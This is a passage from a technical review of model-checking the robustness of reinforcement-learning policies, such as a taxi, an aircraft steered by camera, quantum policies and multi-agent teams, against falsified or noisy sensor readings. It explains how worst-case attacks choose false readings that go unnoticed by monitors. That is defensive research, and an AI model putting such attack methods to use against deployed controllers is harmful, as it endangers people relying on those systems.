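A property impact attack repeats this for every feature and then attacks the deployed policy through the feature with the largest impact. The robot's policy has only one feature, and its impact is |0.0244 − 0.0217| = 0.0027. The absolute value doesn't show that the risk went down, so an attacker who wants more falls has to compare the two probabilities.

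The idea of ranking features this way comes from Chan, Wang and Yeung, who proposed a "static reward impact map" in 2020. They attack one feature, or a small window of features, in every state of a run and record how much reward the policy loses. Gross and colleagues compared the two methods on a simplified version of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken tries to cross a busy road. The player earns a reward of 1 for crossing, and the run ends when the chicken crosses or a car hits it. The expected reward therefore equals the probability of crossing, which is 1 for the trained policy without an attack.

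Gross and colleagues made the reward map by running the game 300 times for each pixel, and the property map by model checking. In both maps, the pixels with the greatest impact lie on the chicken's path. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows that the methods agree on which pixels matter, but not whether they agree on how much those pixels matter. Sampling can also miss small effects. If an attack lowered the probability of crossing from 1 to 0.99, there would still be about a 5% chance that the chicken crossed in all 300 runs.

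### Choosing which failure to cause

In Freeway the reward and the event coincide, so model checking adds only precision, but in the taxi environment different events can lower the reward by similar amounts. In the 2023 published version, Gross and colleagues list a training penalty of 1500 for running out of fuel away from the gas station, and of at least 21 for every other step except a successful drop-off. A taxi that drives around forever with its passenger therefore collects at least as much penalty in 72 steps as it would for running out of fuel. An attacker who only tries to lower the reward could cause either failure, and the total would not show which.

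A PCTL query can describe the second failure separately:

P=?(fuel ≥ 4 U G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass))

G means "always". (Textbook PCTL would need another probability operator in front of G, but the paper's grammar allows this form.) The formula covers runs in which the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel until three things become true and stay true forever: it has finished exactly one job, its tank is not empty, and a passenger is on board. The taxi has then completed its first job and picked up the second passenger, but never delivers them, which Gross and colleagues call a deadlock. The probability of a deadlock is 0 without an attack and 0.19 when they attack a single feature, a flag named "done", with ε = 1.

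The flag's name suggests that it marks the end of a run. If so, its value stays the same while the taxi is driving, and training didn't prepare the network for any other value. The network in the bridge study was also sensitive to a starting flag that rarely changes. An operator could probably catch this attack with a simple check, since the run can't be over while the taxi is still driving. The gradient formula alone doesn't even prevent the flag from taking the value −1.

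### The worst case

The gradient method tries one false reading per state, but there are usually others within the bound. To cover them all, Gross and colleagues pass every allowed reading of the feature to the policy and collect the resulting actions:

Ω(s) = { π(δ(s)) : δ(s) differs from s only in feature fᵢ, and by at most ε }

This is a permissive policy, as in feature abstraction, except that each true value now has its own group of neighbouring values. Storm computes the highest or lowest probability of the event in the resulting MDP, depending on the attacker's goal.

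For the robot, ε = 1 allows the same misreadings as a sensor that can be off by one, so the maximum fall probability is again 0.0476. The impact is 0.0232, which is more than eight times as large as the gradient attack's and in the direction an attacker would want.

Storm's solution also contains the attack. For each state, it gives the action that leads to the maximum, and the attacker only has to find an allowed reading that makes the policy choose this action. The attacker can store these false readings in a table before the run and look them up by true state during it. For the robot, the table has one entry, which replaces a true distance of 1 with a reading of 2. At distance 2, the attacker does best by not changing the reading. The robot moves straight from there to its goal in 80% of runs, and in those runs someone monitoring the sensor would see nothing wrong.

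Gross and colleagues illustrate the same point with a model of five positions, 0 to 4, and ε = 1. With correct readings, the policy never reaches position 2. A single false reading that shows position 1 as position 2 raises the probability of reaching position 2 from 0 to 1.

They call a policy (ε, α)-robust for a query if no ε-bounded attack moves the probability by more than α:

|P\*(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ α

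P(φ) is the probability without an attack, and P\* is the maximum probability under attack if the attacker wants to raise it, or the minimum if they want to lower it. For ε = 1, the robot is robust at α = 0.03 but not at α = 0.02, because 0.0232 is below the first threshold and above the second.

Since α is an absolute difference, users have to choose it with the original risk in mind. Even an α of 0.03 would let the robot's risk more than double, from 0.0244 to 0.0544. The guarantee also covers only one event and one feature at a time, because the definition is based on attacks that change a single feature. Covering all features together would take far more queries. With ε = 1, each of the taxi's ten features has three possible readings, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations in every state. With ε = 2, there are almost ten million.

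### What the attacks achieved

Gross and colleagues trained one network per environment with deep Q-learning. For each event, they compared the largest possible impact through the listed feature (the "worst case") with the impacts of the gradient attack on that feature and on the whole observation.

| Environment | Feature | ε | Event | Worst case | Gradient attack, one feature | Gradient attack, whole observation |
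|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | done | 1 | Never finishes, passenger on board | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi | done | 1 | Never finishes, no passenger | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi | fuel | 2 | Empty tank, passenger on board | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi | y | 2 | Empty tank, no passenger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | x | 1 | Empty tank before first job, station visited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
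| Taxi | x | 1 | Empty tank before first job, station not visited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collision avoidance | x of obstacle 1 | 1 | Collision within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Smart grid | non-renewable energy | 1 | Blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock market | selling price | 1 | Bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The policies are fragile. In eight of the nine rows, an attacker who falsifies a single feature by one or two units can raise the probability of the event by at least 0.44, and in four rows the attacker can make the event certain.

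The one-feature gradient attack finds the worst case in only four rows, including the one where the worst case is 0. In the third row, false fuel readings could make the taxi run out of fuel with a passenger on board every time, but the gradient attack causes this in only a quarter of runs. The attack on the whole observation never causes this failure, but in the fourth row it makes the taxi run out of fuel without a passenger every time. Gross and colleagues explain that some failures still require the policy to make correct decisions. To strand a passenger, the taxi must first find and pick one up, and it presumably cannot do that when all ten of its features are wrong.

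The whole-observation attack has zero impact on the taxi's deadlock, its stranded passengers and the trader's bankruptcy, although the true worst cases are 0.44, 1.00 and 0.81. To a tester who tried only this attack, the taxi and the trader would have appeared safe from these failures. The robot's second network, from the previous section, gives a misleading zero for another reason. Its score is tanh(20 · (d − 1.5)), and it makes exactly the same decisions as the first network. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, this curve is so flat at distances 1 and 2 that the computed gradient is 0. The attack uses the sign of the gradient, which is also 0, so it changes nothing, although the worst case is still 0.0232.

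A worst case of 0 is much more informative. For this policy and this model, the 0 in the second row guarantees that no false reading of "done" within the bound can produce the deadlock without a passenger, however the attacker chooses the readings.

In two rows, the attack on the whole observation does better than the worst-case attack, reaching 0.87 against 0.86 for collisions and 0.98 against 0.95 for blackouts. The worst-case attack, which Gross and colleagues call optimal, is optimal only among attacks on the listed feature. Both attacks have the same limit ε, but under the maximum norm the whole-observation attack can change every feature by up to ε. A policy that passes the robustness check for each feature separately could therefore fail when an attacker changes several at once.

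The worst-case check took between 2 and 65 seconds. In the collision environment it was faster than the one-feature gradient attack, which took 213 seconds. However, it needs more memory, because it has to store an MDP instead of a Markov chain. A defender whose model fits into memory has little reason to rely on the gradient attack.

### Two problems in the printed results

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Gross and colleagues give the probability of a collision as 0.1 without an attack and 0.87 in the worst case under attack, a difference of 0.77, but they report an impact of 0.86. For the blackout, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.97, which also differ by 0.77, but the reported impact is 0.95. If the blackout probability without an attack were 0.2, no attack could change it by more than 0.8, so the reported impacts of 0.95 and 0.98 would be impossible.

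The impacts fit original probabilities of about 0.01 and 0.02, so the baselines are probably misprinted by a factor of ten. The appendix does not explain the mismatch, and the published version repeats the same figures. In the code repository, Gross and his co-authors list a collision probability of 0, but this is for a policy in an environment where the agent never slips, so it doesn't settle the matter. Correcting the baselines would make the attacks look slightly more effective but would not change the conclusions.

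The second problem concerns the two formulas about the gas station. Both rows use the same policy, the same feature and the same ε, so the gradient attack produces the same Markov chain in both. A taxi cannot be certain to visit the station and also certain not to visit it, yet both events have probability 1. The first formula has the form

((jobs = 0 U station) U (jobs = 0 ∧ ¬station)) U (empty ∧ jobs = 0)

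The first formula seems meant to describe a taxi that drives to the station, leaves it and then runs out of fuel. An "until" formula is already true if its right-hand side holds at the start. A taxi that is away from the station and has finished no job therefore satisfies the part in the outer brackets immediately, without ever having to go to the station. The second formula requires the taxi always to be in the station's row or column, which doesn't rule out a visit to the station. Gross and colleagues conclude that an attacker can send the taxi to the station first and let it run out of fuel afterwards, but the printed formulas show only that the attacker can make it run out before it finishes its first job. Storm computed the right probabilities for these formulas, but neither formula describes the intended event.

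### Retraining the taxi

A common defence is adversarial training, in which the policy keeps learning while an attacker manipulates its observations. Gross and colleagues trained the taxi policy for another 5,000 episodes after the original 60,000, attacking the "done" flag throughout. The flag's impact fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of every other feature was then 1. They conclude that the training removed one weakness but made the policy more vulnerable to attacks on all the other features, and they note that earlier studies also found adversarially trained policies less robust against other kinds of attack.

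The new zero again comes from a single gradient attack. Before the training, that attack found less than half of the worst case for the same flag, and the paper reports no worst-case check of the new policy.

The row of ones is also ambiguous. The paper doesn't give the retrained policy's deadlock probability without an attack, so an absolute difference of 1 could be a rise from 0 to 1 or a fall from 1 to 0. If the figures refer to the deadlock query, as the context suggests, a rise would mean that under false readings of any of the nine other features, the taxi still finishes one job, picks up a second passenger and avoids an empty tank forever, every time. A fall would mean that the retrained taxi already gets stuck without an attack, and that a false reading of any feature except "done" breaks the loop. The second explanation requires less of the attacked taxi, and checking the retrained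 policy once without an attack would show whether it is right.

### Attacks on reward

The worst-case construction is closely related to the state-adversarial MDP, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), by Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues. A state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a set B(s) for every state s, which contains the states an attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. The attacker tries to minimize the policy's expected reward.

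If the policy is fixed, finding the best attack is itself an ordinary MDP, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, explain. The attacker becomes the decision-maker, and each of their actions is a false state ŝ from B(s). The policy responds to ŝ, and the environment responds to the policy:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

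The attacker earns the negative of the policy's reward. Gross and colleagues give Storm an MDP with the same structure, except that its choices are the policy's possible actions instead of the false states that would cause them. They replace the reward with a temporal-logic query, and Storm can solve the problem directly because they have a formal model of the environment.

Zhang and colleagues also separate two sources of weakness. A neural network may respond erratically to small changes in its input, but a policy can be fragile even without a network. They computed the optimal policy for a small grid with a target and some traps, and let an attacker shift the observed position by one square. Under the best attack, the agent repeatedly ran into a trap and never reached the target. Similarly, the robot near the edge has a sensible rule, to be careful at 1 and fast at 2, but the rule depends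 on a correct reading. You can't tell from a worst-case impact which of the two weaknesses caused it, and smoothing out the network would fix only the first.

Without an explicit model of the environment, an attacker can still learn by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to choose the false observations and tested it on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. An earlier attack, considered strong, had stopped the robots and left them with less than a tenth of their usual reward. The learned attack made them walk in the wrong direction and earn a large negative reward. As with the taxi, testing with the weaker attack had greatly understated the danger, and the learned attack isn't guaranteed to be the worst possible either.

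They also found that a policy that remembers past observations can resist attacks better than a memoryless one. COOL-MC can measure this defence only if the modeller adds the memory to the state.

The 2020 paper instead computed bounds on the network's outputs for each frame of an Atari game and checked whether any allowed change to the image could alter the chosen action. For its robustly trained networks, no allowed change could alter the action in any frame of Pong or Freeway. The share of frames with this guarantee was 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. If no action can change, the reward can't change either. But if some can, the method gives no information about the consequences. The paper describes a guarantee for the reward itself as out of reach in most tasks because the environments are too complex.

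### Guarantees without a written model

Researchers have since found ways to guarantee rewards in such environments, though each gives up something that the model checker provides on small models. The most scalable is policy smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise blurs the difference between a true observation and a slightly false one, and this limits what an attacker can achieve. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, state the bound as follows. Let p be the probability that the smoothed policy earns at least a given return when nobody attacks it. Under attack, this probability is at least

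Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The attacker's budget τ limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the whole run. If p is 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 for τ = σ, 0.63 for τ = 2σ and 0.25 for τ = 3σ. An attacker who changes one feature by ε at each of 100 steps uses a budget of 10 · ε, so a guarantee of 0.91 would require σ = 10 · ε. That much noise would make many policies perform badly even without an attack.

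Wang and colleagues describe this as the main obstacle in practice, since the guaranteed return quickly drops to zero as the permitted attack grows. Their training method, which directly rewards a larger permitted attack, raises the guaranteed return to up to twice that of earlier methods. The guarantee comes from sampled runs, so it holds with a chosen level of confidence. It applies to the policy with added noise, not to the original policy.

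*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends such guarantees to a measure that also penalises variation in the reward. It gives lower bounds with 99% confidence for a simulated lunar lander, a pole-balancing task and a machine replacement problem. Training a policy to avoid risk generally improves its bound, especially against large attacks, but too much caution worsens it.

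Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation, which keeps the mathematics manageable. The robot example shows how much this assumption can affect the result. The robot starts at distance 2, where an attacker can only make it careful, which lowers its risk to 0.0122. An attacker limited to the first observation therefore cannot raise the risk, while one who can act at every step nearly doubles it.

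Other researchers verify single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes these methods as checking whether bounded sensor noise can make a policy choose an unsafe action in a given state, without considering what happens afterwards. In the worst case, the running time of the exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses small networks for this reason, and describes earlier work as focused on control problems with few dimensions. COOL-MC can handle large networks, but it has to try every reading in every state, which works for integers but not for continuous measurements.

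Verification can also run while the system is operating. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that takes a possibly false observation and computes a set that must contain the true state, provided the attack stays within ε. The filter allows the planned action if it is safe for every state in that set, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. Like model checking, this requires a model of how the system moves.

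*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) comes closest to the worst-case check, which fixes the size of the error and computes the damage. The paper instead fixes the acceptable damage and computes how far the sensor's error probabilities may drift. The worst outcome never improves as the permitted drift grows, so a standard root-finding method can locate the limit. The analysis also covers policies with a finite memory. Suppose the robot's owner accepts a fall probability of up to 4%. If the sensor shows 2 at distance 1 with probability q and is otherwise correct, the fall probability is 0.02 · (1 + q) / (0.82 + 0.02 · q). This reaches 4% at q = 2/3, so the sensor may misread distance 1 up to two-thirds of the time.

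## Random errors: an aircraft steering by camera and a noisy quantum policy

Most sensors err by chance, not because of an attacker, and tests can measure how often. As before, such errors lead to an ordinary Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are averages over the possible readings, with each reading o weighted by N(o | s), the probability that the sensor gives o when the true state is s.

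Suppose the robot near the edge has a sensor that, at distance 1, shows 2 half the time and is otherwise correct. At distance 1 the robot is careful half the time and fast half the time, so it steps towards the edge with probability 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.15. Starting from distance 2, it falls with probability 0.0361. The probability is 0.0244 with a perfect sensor and 0.0476 with one that always shows 1 as 2.

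### Errors that last

Averaging in this way assumes that the error at each step is independent of earlier errors, but real faults often persist. Suppose that half of the robots have a sensor that always reads distance 1 as 2, and the other half have a perfect sensor. Averaged over all robots, the fall probability is 0.0360, almost the same as before, because few runs visit distance 1 more than once. However, the probability is 0.0244 for half of the robots and 0.0476 for the other half.

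In other systems the average changes too, and it can rise or fall. One example is a machine that fails after three wrong readings in a row, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, three given readings are all wrong with probability 0.001. If 10% of the sensors are permanently wrong instead, 10% of the machines fail. Another example is a machine that fails after a single wrong reading, with an error rate of 1%. Over 100 steps, independent errors cause a failure in 63% of runs, while a permanent fault in 1% of the sensors causes a failure in only 1% of runs.

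*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested perception errors in simulated driving and found that their persistence significantly affected safety. Error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of an accident, but a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.5.

### Policies that choose at random

The robot with the unreliable sensor behaves exactly like a robot with a perfect sensor that tosses a coin at distance 1. Many learning algorithms train such stochastic policies directly. The network gives every action a probability π(a | s), and the program draws one of them. Gross and Spieker put these probabilities into the chain as weights:

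Tr^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

In the paper's example, a policy selects the action "up" with probability 0.3, and that action leads from A to B with probability 0.2. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06.

The first version of COOL-MC simplified such policies by always taking the likeliest action. This can hide a lot of risk. If the robot is careful at distance 1 with probability 0.51 and fast with probability 0.49, the simplified check returns 0.0244, but the true fall probability is 0.0359. Gross and Spieker compared the two methods on three trained policies:

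| Environment | Event | Likeliest action only | All actions | States, likeliest only | States, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Chicken crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 | 496 |
| Crazy Climber | Collision | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 | 40,960 |
| Collision avoidance | Collision in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 | 15,625 |

In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the probability that the player gets hit rises from 0 to 1.0. The query has no step limit, so we can't tell from this result how soon the hit happens. Late in training, the policy collected a reward of about 76 per game, at one point per level climbed. A query with a step limit would have been more useful here.

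The simplified check assumes that the policy always takes its most likely action, so it is correct if the operator runs the policy that way too. Otherwise the full check is necessary, and it takes longer. In all three environments its chain has as many states as the whole MDP, so building only the states the policy can reach no longer makes the model smaller, as it usually does. For Crazy Climber, the time rose from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

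### A confusion matrix in place of a camera

Someone can write N down for a sensor with a few possible readings, but this is much harder for a camera, because the same position can produce countless different images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right.

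A trained network handles the perception, and the controller is a simple set of nine rules that the researchers wrote, such as "if the plane seems to be in the centre and heading left, turn right". The study therefore measures how safety depends on the network's errors, but it doesn't examine a trained policy of the kind that COOL-MC checks.

The model sorts the distance into five ranges and the heading into three. Păsăreanu and colleagues then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images with known positions and counted its answers. Such a table of true against predicted values is a confusion matrix. This is the one for the heading:

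| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages in each row are the values of N for that heading. A second matrix does the same for distance. The two matrices replace the camera and the network, so the size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network. For simplicity, the model treats errors in distance and heading as independent, although a blurred image would probably affect both.

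### How the plane fails

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the probability that the plane ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line and the probability that it ever turns more than 35 degrees away from it. They plot the results as curves, but the model in their paper is simple enough that a reader can calculate short runs by hand.

The plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. On the first move, the controller turns right with probability 0.266, mostly because the network misclassifies the straight heading as left. This puts the plane to the right of the line and heading right, and another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. The controller makes that second turn with probability 0.037, nearly always because the network misclassifies the right heading as left. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0098, so about 1% of planes have turned too far after two moves.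 The corresponding failure on the left is about 2,000 times less likely, since the network classifies a left heading correctly almost every time.

The network's average accuracy, 70% for the heading and 62% for the distance, would not have revealed this. The controller makes a wrong first move in 39% of runs but usually corrects it later. The errors that matter are a particular pair, one after the other. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network makes no blatant errors such as confusing the left side of the taxiway with the right, but their matrix for the distance contains eight such images. For the heading, left-right confusion occurs in 211 of 1,972 images and causes most of the early failures.

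### Rejecting doubtful images

The researchers also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used 5,554 further images to find patterns of neuron activity that go with large errors. If an image triggers one of these patterns, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it gives up. The guard accepts 82.1% of the images. On these, the accuracy is 76% for the heading and 66% for the distance. Over three moves, the printed models give these probabilities:

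| Event within three moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 0.0171 | 0.0076 |

A modest gain in accuracy thus cuts both risks by more than half. The guard removes many of the images in which the network mistakes right for left, reducing their share from 10.7% to 4.8%.

The guard depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If the check rejects each image with probability 0.179, ten rejections in a row happen about 3 times in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this tiny risk of giving up as a sign that the mechanism works well. But a camera that faces the sun will still face it a moment later. In the extreme case where all ten images are alike, the system gives up at the first step with probability 0.179.

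### How certain the error rates are

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that uses the counts to compute a confidence interval for the probability of failure. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it. But FACT did not get beyond three moves within two hours, while the model checker PRISM handled 29 in under 0.1 seconds.

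To get that far, they also had to leave out every error that never occurred in the test images. For example, the network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of that error is below about 0.14%. In one small case, they checked the effect of leaving such errors out and found very little difference.

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of test images, but not for differences between those images and the ones the plane will see in use. The study assumes there are no such differences.

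### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network judges the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They made a separate confusion matrix for each condition and computed the probability of either failure over two periods of 20 steps:

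| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all images | 0.307 |

(Each figure is for the worst starting position that the analysis allows. With a probability of at least 0.9, the plane starts in the centre and heading straight.)

The single matrix in the last row models the light as changing at random from one image to the next. Its result, 0.307, is ten times the true figure for a bright day and not much more than half the true figure for a dark one. An even mix of bright and dark runs would average 0.29, so the result is about right as an average but describes hardly any single run. The same is true for the robots whose sensors are permanently good or bad.

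Splitting the data only helps with conditions that somebody has thought of. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes between a new controller and a new environment. The confusion matrix still applies under a new controller, which changes the positions the plane visits but not how often the network errs in a given position. A new environment can change those error rates, and then the matrix no longer fits.

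Even a new controller can make the model inaccurate if the positions are coarse. In the TaxiNet model, everything within 1.6 metres of the line counts as the centre, and the network presumably errs more often near the edge of that range. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, criticise the aircraft study for ignoring this mismatch between a discrete model and a continuous world. They estimate how much the error rate varies inside each range and widen its confidence interval to match. The model then has intervals instead of single probabilities, and the checker finds the worst values within them. For instance, if the robot's sensor misreads distance 1 between 40% and 60% of the time, the fall probability is between 0.0338 and 0.0385. Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on automatic braking in a driving simulator,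 using the object detector YOLO11. Unlike the bounds from simpler methods, theirs held in the experiments.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine a learned vision network with a learned controller. Their test case is a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They compute a guarantee from error rates given as intervals, then collect data in a new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there lie within those intervals. They do this for each state and report the median, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median can be high even if the error rates fall outside the intervals in almost half the states, and those could be the dangerous ones.

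In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the failures. Their network returns a set of possible positions instead of a single one, and a filter allows only actions that are safe enough for every position in the set. In a simulated taxiing task, this generally reduced failures, but the filter sometimes left no allowed action and the vehicle got stuck. With sets designed to contain the true position 95% of the time, the vehicle completed more runs than with a filter that uses a single estimate. With 99% or more, the sets grew so large that it completed fewer. Scarbro and Mangal's later filter also uses earlier observations, which makes it safer than existing methods in their four test cases. However, the version with a full guarantee is too slow for the largest models.

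### Noise inside a quantum circuit

Randomness can also arise after the observation, in the hardware that runs the policy. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) studied policies that run on a quantum circuit. Measuring a qubit in such a circuit gives 0 or 1, each with a certain probability, so these policies are stochastic even on perfect hardware. Noise changes their action probabilities.

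Gross's method, QVerifier, calculates this shift. It encodes the state s as a matrix ρ₀(s), applies the trained circuit U and then the noise ℰ, and reads off the probability of each action a:

π^ℰ(a | s) = ⟨a| ℰ(U ρ₀(s) U†) |a⟩

The expression on the right is the diagonal entry for action a in the final matrix. In the experiments, noise acts after every gate of the circuit, not just at the end. The action probabilities then become the weights in the Markov chain, which Storm checks.

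Gross tested four types of noise. To see how they differ, suppose a single qubit controls the robot near the edge. A measured 0 means careful and a 1 means fast, and without noise the qubit gives 0 at distance 1 and 1 at distance 2. Now let noise of strength 0.1 act just before the measurement:

| Noise | What it does | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0244 |
| Bit flip | Swaps 0 and 1 | 0.0252 |
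| Phase flip | Changes the qubit's phase, which only later gates could turn into a different result | 0.0244 |
| Depolarizing | Applies one of three errors at random, two of which swap 0 and 1 | 0.0249 |
| Amplitude damping | Lets a 1 decay to 0 | 0.0229 |

Amplitude damping makes the robot safer, simply because 0 happens to stand for the careful action.

Gross trained one quantum and one classical policy for each of three small environments. Without noise, Storm returned these probabilities:

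| Environment | Event | Quantum | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Reaches the goal | 0.621 | 0.7 |
| Frozen Lake | Reaches the goal | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake | Moves along the top row, then falls into a hole | 0.124 | 0.061 |
| Ski | Reaches the goal | 0.437 | 0.45 |

The classical policies did better on all four queries. Gross then added noise and recomputed the three probabilities of reaching the goal. Bit flips lowered all of them, and depolarizing noise did the most damage overall. Phase flips slightly improved the Ski policy. A low level of amplitude damping helped it much more, raising its probability to 27% above the classical policy's, or about 0.57 if the percentage is relative. The benefit disappeared with stronger damping.

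In Ski, the correct action alternates between left and right, and a mistake usually causes a crash. If every mistake did, reaching the goal would take five correct choices in a row. A success rate of 0.437 would then mean a probability of about 0.85 of making each choice correctly, and 0.57 would mean about 0.89, so a small shift in the action probabilities is enough to explain the difference. Gross suggests that mild damping may stabilise a policy. Alternatively, the damping may just have favoured an action that this policy chose too rarely, as in the robot example. He did not aim for strong policies, and a well-trained one would have less to gain from a lucky shift.

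He did not test how noise affects the chance of falling into the hole, the only dangerous event among the four queries. In Frozen Lake, the quantum policy reaches the goal only 3% of the time even without noise, so noise can't lower that curve much.

The calculation is exact for the assumed noise, but real hardware may behave differently. It also requires simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer, where every additional qubit quadruples the size of the matrix. Checking the quantum policy for Freeway took 84 seconds, compared with 4 for the classical one. As with the robot's sensor, the noise starts afresh at every decision. Gross excludes noise that changes over time, so QVerifier cannot check a device that slowly drifts out of calibration during a run.

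## Teams of agents defended by noise filters

An operator who expects false readings can put a denoiser between the sensor and the policy. A denoiser is a filter, usually a second neural network, that tries to restore the true observation before the policy acts. The policy stays the same, but the denoiser can make mistakes, including altering correct readings. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) uses COOL-MC to check the attack, denoiser and policy as one system. The policies control teams of agents, and COOL-MC first has to treat each team as a single agent.

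### A team as one policy

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at the same time and share one reward. Each agent has its own network and observation, which may cover only part of the state.

One of the paper's models is the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about shared resources. Three philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. At every step, each chooses to think or to eat. Eating takes two forks, and any two philosophers share one, so only one can eat at a time. The run ends if two philosophers reach for the same fork or if one of them starves.

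Gross and colleagues combine the three choices into one joint action, such as (eat, think, think). The networks together then form a joint policy:

π(s) = (π₁(O₁(s)), …, πₙ(Oₙ(s)))

At each state, COOL-MC computes what every agent observes, queries each agent's network, and follows the resulting joint action. This gives an ordinary induced Markov chain. No agent has to see the whole state, but the paper requires that the agents' observations together reveal it.

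Checking the philosophers one at a time would not be enough, because eating is a sensible choice for a hungry philosopher and only becomes an error if a neighbour eats too. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* lists it as an open question when separate checks of the agents can guarantee the team's safety.

### Attack, denoiser and policy in one chain

To build the chain for a team that is both attacked and defended, COOL-MC does the following at each state s:

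1. Compute the true observation Oᵢ(s) of each agent i.
2. Apply the attack δᵢ, which is the gradient-sign method from the single-agent study. It shifts each feature by at most 0.1.
3. Pass the false observation through the agent's denoiser Dᵢ.
4. Pass the result to the agent's network, which returns the action aᵢ = πᵢ(Dᵢ(δᵢ(Oᵢ(s)))).
5. Combine the agents' actions and follow the joint action from the true state s.

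Omitting step 2 gives the chain for a defended team that is not under attack, while omitting step 3 gives the chain for an undefended team under attack. The attack and the denoiser are fixed functions, so every state still has exactly one joint action and Storm returns a single probability. The paper does not define a worst-case variant.

By the paper's definition, a denoiser succeeds if the agent takes the same action as it would with the true observation. A denoiser can therefore succeed even if it restores the wrong observation.

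Gross and colleagues tested one denoiser design, with four layers of 1,048 neurons and a separate network for each agent. The training data paired attacked observations with the true ones, and also paired true observations with themselves so that the denoiser would learn to leave clean observations unchanged.

### Three small teams

The second model is a job shop in which four machines, each controlled by one agent, have to finish two jobs before a deadline. Energy prices vary, and each operation has a 10% chance of a delay. The run ends early if two machines work on the same job at once, if an operation starts before those it depends on, or if the money runs out. In the third model, three trains have to reach their destinations without colliding, and malfunctions stop a train in 5% of cases.

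Storm returned these probabilities:

| Team | Event | No attack, no denoiser | Attack only | Denoiser only | Attack and denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | Jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Job shop | Two machines on one job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Job shop | Wrong order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Job shop | Out of time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job shop | Out of money | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
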